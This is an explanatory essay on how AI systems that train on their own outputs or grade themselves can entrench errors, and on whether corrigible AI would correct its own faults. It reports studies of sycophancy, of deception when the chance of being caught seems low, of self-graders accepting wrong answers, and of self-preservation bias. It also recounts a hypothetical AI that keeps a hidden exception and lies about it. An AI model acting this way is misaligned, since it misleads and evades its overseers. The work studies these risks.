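Chauhan and colleagues varied the source of the key. In some runs it came from the model's own program, and in others from a program written for the same description by a copy of the model without the planted error. For comparison, they trained the model on unrelated tasks. The table gives the share of right answers after three rounds, on questions that expose the misreading.

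| Run | Before self-play | Unrelated tasks | Model's own key | Key from the error-free copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 3% | 2% | 0% | 58% |
| Strong planting, second run | 3% | 2% | 1% | 28% |
| Weak planting, first run | 5% | 4% | 2% | 23% |
| Weak planting, second run | 5% | 4% | 3% | 29% |

With its own key, the model almost never gave the right answer. All 1,302 of its keys that the researchers checked across three rounds contained the misreading. In the model with the weakly planted misreading, the error became more common, rising from 75% to 83% in one run and 88% in the other, mainly because the model made fewer counting mistakes while applying it. The researchers point out that the failure is close to inevitable once the error has reached the model's programs, and they had trained the model to write such programs.

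More surprisingly, a correct key was sometimes not enough to correct a mistake. The researchers had also taught the model to count from zero when asked for "the *k*-th smallest" number, so that it gave the third smallest when asked for the second. The model made this mistake in at least 99% of its attempts. At the start of one run, the error-free copy supplied the right key for 395 of the 428 tasks that the researchers could check, but only one task on this topic passed the filter, so training hardly ever used the evidence against the mistake. After six rounds, the model still made it 96% of the time.

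The "at most" error was slightly less firm, which made it possible to correct. In the most successful run, 9 tasks on that topic passed the filter in the first round and 114 in the fourth, as correct answers became more common. After six rounds, the model answered 88% of the questions correctly. Even a very firm belief can change despite the filter. In one other run, the rate of the "*k*-th smallest" error suddenly fell to 61%, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

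Running code worked well for correcting errors about what the code itself does. Python rounds 54.5 to 54 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but the original model usually predicted 55. Running the code gives the correct answer whatever the model predicts. Three rounds of training on such answers cut this error from about 61% to 4% in both runs.

### Corrections that bring new errors

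A model can replace one false belief with another. As the model learned to include the limit when counting, it also began to include numbers slightly above the limit. In one case, it listed 17 among the prices that were "at most 16".

Chauhan and colleagues found this by testing lists that did not contain the limit, where the old misreading happened to give the right answer. Testing only for the original error would have shown it almost completely cured. Before self-play, the model counted too many numbers in 1% to 7% of its attempts at questions with these lists. After three rounds with the correct key, the rate was 18% to 38%, and in the most successful run it reached 46% after six rounds.

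The training tasks may explain the new error. Of 10,924 tasks about "at most", only 4 had a list that didn't include the limit itself, so nearly every correction trained the model to count one more value. Those corrections fit both the true rule and the rule "count up to the nearest number at or above the limit". The loop also scored attempts only by their final answers. In 11% of the explanations that the researchers could check, the model listed a number above the limit and still reached the right total. Training then reinforced the faulty explanation along with the answer.

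The obvious remedy was to ask the model for lists without the limit, but it wrote none in the 2,061 tasks that the researchers could check. The error-free copy wrote such lists in 27% of its tasks. The model learned to include the limit from the planted examples, which all had it in their lists.

Both versions of the model also often changed the description instead of the list, a habit that did not come from the planting. They added a clause such as "the cap itself does not count", which makes the misreading's answer correct, so even a key from the error-free copy matches it. The researchers had identified lists without the limit by checking whether the two keys matched, and discovered only afterwards that this had selected the wrong tasks. They therefore could not test whether the missing cases would have prevented the new error.

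This was a small experiment on one small model, with two main runs for each strength of planting, and the results varied widely between runs. The key that worked best also came from a copy the researchers knew was free of the "at most" error. Developers usually don't know which errors their model has, so they can't choose a key-writer this way. Even the copy without the "at most" error counted from zero in 5% to 34% of its keys for the "*k*-th smallest" tasks.

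### Graders that prefer their own answers

Many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving advice, have no answer that a program could compute. Developers often use a language model to grade answers to these tasks, and the model may grade its own work. A grader shows self-preference if it rates its own answers higher than equally good answers from others.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. Hiding the models' names did not eliminate this bias, and revealing them reduced it slightly.

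A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of strong models' self-preference was justified. Models still favoured some of their own wrong answers, especially on questions they answered badly. They did this less when they wrote a long chain of thought before giving a verdict.

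A weak grader may also accept a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by comparing graders' votes on their own answers with their votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier work remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference. Graders also differ in whose answers they favour. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a test of 20 graders on answers of equal quality, from *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

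Self-preference is therefore common but not universal. Even a model without this bias has trouble grading its own work, because the gaps in its knowledge that produced a wrong answer can also prevent it from detecting the mistake.

### When self-grading becomes training

Training can turn a grader's slight preference into a large one. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes how this happens with the length of answers. The people who label training data tend to prefer longer answers, and a grader trained on their labels does too. Each round of self-training rewards long answers, so the next version of the model writes longer ones, and the grader then picks the longest of those.

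*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found self-bias across six families of models that revised or rewarded their own work. The models' revisions became more fluent but not necessarily better as translations, and larger models and models with outside feedback were less biased. According to *CREAM* (2024), small models are especially likely to be overconfident when judging their own answers, so unreliable training data builds up.

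*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far a model's judgments of its own answers can drift from their actual correctness. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and trained on those judgments. Zhou checked the answers against a key that the model never saw.

The model accepted 72% of its own answers before training and 94% afterwards, though only about 20% were correct at either point. It had learned to write wrong answers that passed its own check, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the model's ratings of its answers did not become inflated in this way.

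The gap between the share of answers the model accepts and the share that are correct is:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected)

The gap can't be larger than 1 − accuracy, because a model that is usually right has few wrong answers to accept. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. When models reasoned normally, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points. Self-grading is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

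When Zhou showed the grader an answer and told it to recompute the solution, the grader still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading. The displayed answer had apparently influenced the recalculation, much as an expectation can influence the experience that ought to correct it. But this method depends on the grader being able to solve the problem, as it usually could here. If the grader makes the same mistake as the model, it will still accept the wrong answer.

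Another method has the model attempt a problem many times and treats the most common answer as correct. The rewards can be mostly right even when the majority answers are mostly wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Most wrong attempts did not match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly received no reward.

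With longer training, the model may learn to agree with itself while becoming less accurate. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave "0" as its final answer. It also answered "0" to an unrelated problem about a spinning wheel. Since all its attempts agreed, it received the full reward both times.

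Some outside information can prevent this. *Checking the Checkers* reports that correct answers for 20% of the problems were enough in one experiment, provided that researchers targeted specific problems rather than choosing at random. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when a model can safely train without any outside answers.

### Model collapse

Training on a model's output can make later models worse even when nobody grades that output. In model collapse, successive models learn from text that earlier models wrote, and gradually lose variety and quality. Rare content is likely to disappear first. If a fact appears in 1% of a model's documents, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A new model trained only on that sample can't learn the fact, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

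Adding fresh documents from outside is the natural remedy because they could bring the fact back, but it is less clear how well this works. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe a 2024 result by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of model-written data can trigger collapse, meaning that a larger training set no longer improves the model.

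Model collapse destroys information without protecting any particular belief. It could still help entrench an error if the correct answer is among the rare information that disappears.

### Outside graders with the same blind spots

A developer could avoid self-grading by using one or more different models as graders. How much this helps depends on whether the graders make different mistakes. If each of three graders misses 20% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of errors will get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 20% will get through.

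Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They could not simply count how often two models agreed, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. They therefore used:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

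A score of zero means two models agree no more often than expected from their accuracy. The measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models tend to give and how confident they are.

All nine graders tested gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

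A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers also improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes. Yet across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish that it caused the graders' bias.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Even unrelated models would agree more than 33% of the time, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the graders' task is just as hard whatever the reason for the overlap.

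A vote among models can be worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted. Confidence is also weak evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a few questions on which GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave the same wrong answer, though the sample was small.

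In Zhou's experiment, graders from other model families also accepted more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which accepted an answer only if all three did, accepted 44% of wrong answers before the training and 55% after it. The panel accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if the graders' mistakes had been unrelated, so shared mistakes explain only part of the problem, and most of it came from each grader accepting too many wrong answers.

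Checks that don't rely on a language model's opinion are more dependable. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and concluded that systems improve themselves most where the check is strongest. They rank formal proof checkers as the strongest check and a model's unaided opinion of itself as the weakest. But neither a proof checker nor the computer that ran the programs in the self-play experiment can detect whether the model has written down the right problem.

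### Self-confirming equilibrium

Even a system that doesn't write its own answer key or grade itself can sustain an error if its actions determine what it observes. Economists call it a self-confirming equilibrium when someone's false belief leads to actions whose results fit the belief. For example, someone who avoids a good restaurant because they think it is terrible won't find out that it is good.

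Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this idea to sycophancy. In their model, an AI system can either agree with a mistaken user or answer honestly, and people then approve or disapprove. The system wants approval, but wrongly assumes that agreement and honesty are opposites, so that if people approve of agreement with probability θ, they must approve of honesty with probability 1 − θ. The value of θ that best fits what it has observed is:

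θ = *s* × *p*ₛ + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*ₕ)

Here *s* is the share of the system's answers that agree with the user, and *p*ₛ and *p*ₕ are the true chances that an agreeing answer and an honest answer will be approved. The system agrees with the user if θ is above 0.5 and answers honestly if θ is below 0.5.

Suppose people approve of 70% of answers that agree with them and 80% of honest ones. Honesty is the better choice, but whether the system learns this depends on its state at the start of training.

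| Share of answers that agree | Estimated θ | What the system does next |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | Answers honestly |
| 50% | 0.45 | Answers honestly |
| 70% | 0.55 | Agrees |
| 100% | 0.70 | Agrees |

A system that always agrees gets 70% approval, as its estimate predicts, and calculates that honest answers would get only 30%. It never observes anything that could contradict this, because it never answers honestly. In this example, a system ends up always agreeing if it starts by agreeing more than 60% of the time, and always honest if it starts below that.

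A system that treated the two approval rates as separate, and tried both kinds of answer often enough, would learn that honesty does better. When a system makes the false assumption, developers can be sure of an honest result only if people approve of honest answers more than half the time and of agreeing answers less than half the time. If both rates are below half, the system switches back and forth, because giving either kind of answer makes the other look better.

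The researchers tested these predictions on six language models by showing each model its recent choices and rewards, and the results broadly matched. For example, when both kinds of answer usually earned rewards, some runs settled on agreement and others on honesty. But the models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiment shows how they respond to feedback within a conversation. It doesn't show that ordinary training gives models the false assumption.

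Xu and colleagues also studied a system whose possible beliefs exclude the truth. It earned 10 points for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 if caught, so deception scored higher on average only if the chance of being caught was below 45%. In one set of runs, all six models received instructions implying that this chance was at most 10%. They continued to deceive almost every time, even as the real chance approached 100% and they saw repeated failures. Since the instructions had supplied the belief, this may show obedience more than an inability to learn.

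A false belief can also keep a system honest. In another set of runs, the same models received instructions implying at least a 90% chance of being caught if they tried deception. They almost never tried it, even when nobody would have caught them, so they had little opportunity to learn that deception was safe.

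## Which mechanisms depend on being human?

People often care about keeping a belief because giving it up can hurt their pride, leave them with conflicting thoughts, lose them friends or reopen a question they wanted settled. A model trained on its own judgments can entrench an error without caring about it. If human beliefs resist correction mainly because people care about keeping them, an AI system with no similar motive might be easier to correct.

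### The psychological immune system

*Troubles with Bayesianism* (Mandelbaum, 2018) argues that people revise their beliefs more to protect their sense of who they are than to get closer to the truth. Evidence against a belief causes discomfort, and people adjust their beliefs to relieve it. Mandelbaum calls this process a psychological immune system, which responds most strongly to threats to beliefs that a person identifies with. For example, most people would shrug if mathematicians told them that the laws of arithmetic could have been different, but would argue if ethicists told them that they were extremely immoral.

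Resistance to evidence doesn't prove this, since even a perfect Bayesian may distrust a source. Mandelbaum therefore looks for people who accept evidence against a belief and then hold the belief more strongly. The main example is a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson. Participants read a made-up article about newly discovered letters in which the writers of the New Testament admitted stealing Jesus's body and inventing the resurrection. The experimenters said that the World Council of Churches had asked *The New York Times* not to publish the article.

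| Belief beforehand | Response to the article | Belief afterwards that Jesus was the Son of God |
|---|---|---|
| Did not believe | Mostly accepted it | Weaker |
| Believed | Rejected it | Unchanged |
| Believed | Accepted it | Stronger |

A Bayesian could suggest that believers saw the article as a trick and reasoned that nobody would bother to attack a false religion. Mandelbaum replies that this could explain stronger belief only among people who rejected the article, but belief grew among those who accepted it.

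That is a good reply, but Batson did not randomly assign people to accept the article, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that affected their answers. Mandelbaum's other evidence includes Dorothy Martin's flood prophecy and the first death penalty experiment, both of which look weaker now than in 2018.

### The Bayesian reply

Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, objects that Mandelbaum's theory predicts too much resistance. People constantly change their minds about trivial facts, and sometimes about politics or religion. In one study from the 2016 American election, people who saw opposing political views on Facebook became less polarised. In other studies, strong partisans gave more moderate answers when they were paid small amounts for correct ones. Some of the apparent irrationality may therefore be a way of showing loyalty, and Batson's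 believers may have been affirming their faith when they filled in the second questionnaire.

Haydar also proposes a mechanism that doesn't involve protecting a self. Nobody can consider all the evidence they have ever seen, so the mind updates on a sample of it. If evidence that proved useful before is more likely to enter the sample, the sample will favour existing beliefs. Suppose someone knows as many good arguments for a view as against it, but those in favour come to mind three times as often. Of the next eight arguments they think of, about six will be in favour, and the view will seem well supported.

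Haydar acknowledges that how the mind selects evidence is still poorly understood. But the dispute between Haydar and Mandelbaum matters for AI, because a program could select evidence in the same way. An AI system that searches its own notes would be biased in this way if the search favoured notes that had been useful before. Mandelbaum's account, by contrast, would require the system to have something like a self to defend.

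### Protecting a self-image

Thinking well of themselves helps people act with confidence, but it also makes it harder for them to judge criticism fairly. An AI system would have a similar bias if it judged evidence differently because the evidence was about the system itself.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match the names of AI models with pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war". On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. The website's instructions apparently identify the model as ChatGPT, and the API's do not, so the researchers tried giving the model an identity themselves.

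| How GPT-4o received the task | Answers favouring "GPT" over "Claude" |
|---|---|
| Through the website | 90.1% |
| Through the API, with no stated identity | 51.3% |
| Through the API, with the statement that it was ChatGPT | 91.2% |
| Through the API, with the statement that it was Claude | 0.4% |

The stated identity also affected practical judgments, though only slightly. When identified as ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave an average rating of 5.17 to a job applicant who praised ChatGPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. Across tests of job applicants, security software and medical chatbots, two models significantly favoured the option that matched their stated identity in 20 of 24 comparisons.

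People build a self-image over many years, and no experimenter could replace it with someone else's. GPT-4o's preference depended on one line of text, which a developer can delete. The experiments also measured favouritism, which is only part of what Mandelbaum describes, and did not test whether a model rejects evidence of its own mistakes.

### The discomfort of inconsistency

The discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts can push people to resolve the conflict, sometimes by discounting the evidence. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns that smoking is deadly. Instead of quitting, the smoker may question the research or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

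An AI counterpart to cognitive dissonance would be an internal state that arises from inconsistency and leads the system to change its beliefs. Relieving that state another way should then reduce the change. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) notes that this happens in people, whose attitudes shift much less in dissonance experiments if they can first affirm an important personal value.

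Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for dissonance in GPT-4o using induced compliance. In each of the 900 conversations in their second study, the model wrote an essay for the Russian leader Vladimir Putin, against him, or about a topic in statistics. In half of the conversations, the researchers told it which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then told the model to ignore the essay and rate Putin from its general knowledge. The table gives the average ratings, in standard deviations from the average for the whole study.

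| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| On statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Most of the effect appeared even when no choice was offered. A favourable essay in the context makes further favourable statements more likely. Lehr and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the result, but argue that it doesn't explain why offering a choice increased the gap between the two kinds of essay from 1.76 to 2.32. Differences in the quality of the essays did not explain the increase either.

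In the commentary *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues reported that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. If so, the model may not have been reconciling its opinion with its own behaviour. They added that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can have large effects, which might explain why offering the model a choice made a difference. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and presented new data that they say invalidate the commentary's evidence.

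The comparison with people is also less clear than it once seemed, because free choice made no significant difference to people's attitudes in the replication across 39 laboratories. GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the people in psychology textbooks than the people in that replication, as we might expect if it had learned the effect from text. Other models may not show dissonance. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* reports that a minimal language-model character did not change its attitudes in any of three classic dissonance experiments.

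At least one model also seems to lack people's reluctance to admit that they have wasted time or money. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whether to continue projects with poor prospects. Past investment makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue, but it made almost no difference to the model. Bose suggests that people's pride and fear of regret may explain the contrast, but notes that behaviour can't establish this.

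### Belonging to a group

Groups give people friendship, practical help and a reputation. Someone who abandons a group's beliefs may lose all of these, so keeping a false belief can be in that person's interest. An AI system would face similar pressure if people or other systems treated it better for expressing certain views and it adjusted its judgments in response.

A chatbot has no friends to lose, but developers can give it a persona by instructing it to respond as a particular kind of person. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models eight personas with different political and social identities. Models with personas were up to 9% worse at distinguishing true headlines from false ones. Those with political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate evidence about gun control correctly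 when the right answer suited their side. A 90% increase would raise a success rate from 40% to 76%. Both figures are the largest effects, and typical effects were smaller. Prompts intended to reduce the bias mostly failed.

A model that reasons like a partisan after receiving a partisan persona may just be following instructions. So in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on ten models without personas. In one of the original studies, people read about an energy law and where the parties stood on it. Those who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved toward their own party's position.

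For each study, Pate and colleagues compared how opinions varied across conditions in models and in people. Nine models gave enough answers for at least one comparison, and their average scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. None closely matched the human pattern. But a model without a party has no party loyalty to justify, so the experiments may not have given it a motive.

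*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that group loyalty also weakened without personas. After models answered a question correctly, the researchers showed them two different wrong answers, one from an AI agent with a similar persona and one from an agent with a dissimilar persona. The models adopted the similar agent's answer more often, but this preference fell close to zero when the researchers removed the persona descriptions.

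However, models can show some bias toward a group without being assigned a persona. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training, and some with it, favoured the group called "we" and disparaged others. The models had no group of their own, so they were probably continuing patterns from human writing.

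### The wish for certainty

Some people have a strong need for closure because a definite answer relieves their uncertainty and lets them act. An AI system would have a counterpart to this need if it stopped checking an answer early even though it had time and compute to spare and more checking would improve its results. Before concluding this, developers would have to rule out simpler causes, such as training that penalised long responses.

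Training can also make a model sound certain without any such wish. Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt. If the grader instead subtracts one point for a wrong answer, guessing loses 0.6 points on average, so the model scores higher by admitting doubt.

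### Imitation, disposition or a real stake?

A model that shows a human bias may be imitating what people do in the texts it learned from. It may also have a disposition of its own, which would appear even without a persona or a famous experiment to copy. Or it may have a real stake in being right, so that being wrong threatens something it acts to protect.

Bose tested for imitation by varying whether the prompt named the experiment. In Solomon Asch's study of conformity, about a third of people agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When the prompt described the task as routine, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it did so 83.3% of the time, and some of its responses gave the correct answer before switching to the group's. With invented symbols in place of lines, the rate fell to 39.2%. Two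 Llama models almost never conformed in either case.

This looks like imitation, but naming the experiment may also have worked as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests giving the experiment the wrong name to see whether the model then shows the bias the name implies.

A habit imitated from human text can also become a disposition if it appears in many situations. Kumaran and colleagues' model held on to answers that appeared to be its own even though it was not asked to play a person, which suggests some kind of disposition. An ordinary chatbot always has some persona, however, because its developer usually gives it an identity in its instructions.

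Testing whether a model has a stake is harder. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, propose asking a model to judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor. An impartial judge would reach the same verdict both times. But a model that changed its verdict might be imitating stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so the test would be more convincing if the model also had to give something up to protect itself. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation.

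| Test | Imitation | Disposition | Real stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove personas and signs of a famous experiment | Bias mostly disappears | Bias remains | Bias remains |
| Let the model give up points to avoid a check on its answer | It pays if the role suggests it should | It has no reason to pay | It pays even without a role |
| Remove whatever the model would lose by being wrong | Little change | Little change | Bias shrinks |

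These tests would work best together and in unfamiliar situations, because earlier training might have rewarded the model for avoiding checks. Even a model that passed them all might not feel anything. So far, the results of the experiments with personas, essays and famous studies can all be explained without assuming that the model has anything at stake.

### Correcting people and correcting machines

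Developers can restore a model's earlier weights if they have saved them, whereas psychologists can't return a participant to the moment before an experiment. A restored model has no memory of the error or embarrassment about it. Users can also start a new conversation to clear a mistake from the context.

AI systems are also much easier to test than people. Bose's dataset contains 41,904 trials. In the Putin experiments, researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one answer couldn't influence the next. Researchers can also hide a model's first answer, change its stated identity or examine its activations.

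These advantages have limits. Someone who tested GPT-4o only through the API would have missed the strong self-preference that appeared on the website. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin also seemed to vary between days and accounts, so the researchers had to compare conversations from the same day and account. Restoring old weights helps only if developers know about an error and have a copy from before it appeared. If the error came from the original training text, every usable copy may contain it.

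People who share a false belief usually differ in other ways, so some may notice a problem that others miss. Copies of one model are much more alike. Bose found that this similarity disrupted an experiment in which gpt-oss-120B was asked to estimate how many others shared its preferences, because repeated answers from one model agreed far more than a group of people would. But developers can correct every copy with a single update, while people have to change their minds one at a time.

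People also have experiences that nobody selected to fit their beliefs. Edgar Welch, for example, went to the pizza restaurant and found no captive children. A language model depends on what its training data, users and tools supply. If it treats 450 °F as the right temperature for baking cakes, writing more recipes won't reveal the error. Someone has to bake a cake and report the result, and the model has to accept the report.

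## Would a self-modifying AI correct its errors or seal them in?

An AI system would be more likely to accept a report of its own error if it wanted people to find its mistakes. Christiano (2017) argued in *Corrigibility* that even a system only roughly aligned with its overseer would want this, and would build successors that want it more. If so, repeated self-revision should remove errors instead of entrenching them.

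### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses "corrigible" broadly to describe a system that accepts correction and also helps people find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control of it.

Most systems with goals would prefer successors that share their own preferences. A system with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would therefore pass on the distortion, and later systems might add to it. A corrigible system instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet fully share them itself. The argument then has four steps:

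1. The system knows roughly, but not exactly, what its overseer wants.
2. That is enough for it to work out that the overseer would like it to know more exactly.
3. The system therefore helps to close the gap, in itself or in its successor.
4. The successor starts with a smaller gap and does the same.

Many starting points lead to the same place, so developers only need to get close enough. Christiano compares the usual picture of AI development to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. Developing corrigible systems would be more like walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes guide a walker back.

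The human wishes that matter most may be the easiest to learn. A system can predict that someone wants the off button to work, or would object to a lie, without a detailed model of that person. Christiano expects smarter systems to make such predictions better.

The argument doesn't apply to a system that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term goals. Christiano thinks a slight difference in values could turn such a system into an adversary, much as a reversed sign made Carey's robot ignore its off switch. He also accepts that some small changes could make even a corrigible system lose its corrigibility, and that one that has learned corrigibility from examples may fail in unfamiliar situations.

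### Recognising the gap

A system that knows its understanding is imperfect may still be unable to find the imperfections. Suppose an assistant has come to believe that its overseer likes reports without bad news, when she actually wants the bad news first. It uses this belief to grade two possible successors. It gives full marks to the one that leaves out a failed experiment and takes marks off the one that reports the failure. The assistant therefore chooses the worse successor, even though it is trying to serve its overseer better.

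Step 3 therefore requires a working way to detect errors as well as good intentions. The model that misread "at most" and wrote that misreading into its answer keys would not have caught the mistake just by wanting to please its developers.

Christiano could reply that the overseer is also looking for errors. She may notice that the reports are suspiciously positive, and a corrigible assistant will accept her complaint. That is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on someone outside the system. The assistant no longer has to find its own errors, as long as it lets other people find and fix them.

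### The space probe

*On corrigibility and its basin* (Hobson, 2022) includes this outside help in its definition of the basin, which contains every program corrigible enough for its human programmers to make it fully corrigible. Hobson's example is an AI that works perfectly except that it shuts down whenever it sees a picture of a banana. Its programmers can ask whether it has any glitches and then tell it to remove this one.

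The size of the basin then depends on the programmers' skill. Even an empty Python editor would be in the basin for a hypothetical brilliant AI programmer, because that person could write a corrigible AI from scratch, which Hobson could not do even with a week to think.

In an online discussion, Hobson compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that engineers can reach only by radio. As long as the probe receives signals and reprograms itself on command, they can repair almost anything, and can even change the programming language it accepts. An awkward new language would make later repairs harder. If they accidentally upload software that doesn't work, the probe will stop responding to signals, and they won't be able to fix it.

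A small fault in the receiver could be permanent, whereas the engineers could live with a serious fault in the camera. In an AI system, the equivalent of the receiver includes whatever the system uses to interpret a correction and decide whether to trust it. The robot that stopped deferring to people because it blamed every objection on human error had a fault in this part.

### Can corrigibility drift away?

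The AI researcher Steve Byrnes replied to Hobson that people could fix most but not all faults this way, so a system that runs long enough will probably develop a fault that it doesn't correct. Byrnes illustrated this with a story about an AI that tries to do whatever its supervisor wants.

The AI studies psychology to understand its supervisor better, and learns how much she cares about her best friend. Because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it comes to care about the friend too. It wonders what it would do if the supervisor tried to hurt the friend, and decides to make one small exception to its policy of helping the supervisor. If she later tells it to obey her without exceptions, it keeps this exception and lies about it.

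The AI in the story need not have any false beliefs. It makes the exception because it knows that the supervisor might turn against her friend. By its new values, the exception isn't an error, so the AI won't remove it when searching for errors.

Another participant in the discussion answered that any goal can drift, whether corrigibility or making money, and that an intelligent agent should know how to keep its goals stable. Such an agent, given a definition of corrigibility that was 95% correct, would help people correct the rest. Byrnes agreed that drift is a general problem, but doubted that a system would learn to prevent it before becoming capable enough to be dangerous. It can't know how a new idea will affect its goals until it has had the idea, and by then it may not want to change back.

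Byrnes also questioned what "95% correct" means. A system that always obeys its supervisor, except that it refuses to let the Amazon's frogs go extinct, would behave perfectly in nearly every situation but would resist any attempt to remove the exception. The number of situations in which a system behaves well is therefore a poor measure of how close it is to being corrigible.

Byrnes says that the story about the friend is made up and anthropomorphic, and that the original argument for a basin seems to rest on the same kind of story. Neither story shows how likely its outcome is. The frog example needs fewer assumptions because it shows only that a nearly corrigible system could resist the last correction.

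The researcher Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that it has nothing else to protect. This would rule out a built-in exception for frogs, though perhaps not one the system developed later. According to the notes to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work has followed, and the field still needs benchmarks and training runs to test the idea.

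### Faults that appear only later

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) accepts that people and a cooperative AI would fix the faults they could see, but expects them to run out of visible faults before they fix the most important ones.

Gillen compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They will soon find and fix any leaks, but the ship must also survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no lake can produce such waves or that much rust. The builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and must strengthen the ship against conditions they have never observed.

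Developers test an AI while it has little power and hasn't thought much about how to improve itself. The harder test comes later, after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and examined its own habits. A person might behave well for years out of habit, then think carefully about the habit and drop it. Watching for bad behaviour during those years would not have revealed the fault, because the person was still behaving well.

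The AI can't report such a fault either. Gillen argues that the AI is "in the same position as the AI researcher" for most of these future changes and can only speculate about what they will reveal. This challenges step 3, because the AI may be willing to close the gap but unable to detect it yet.

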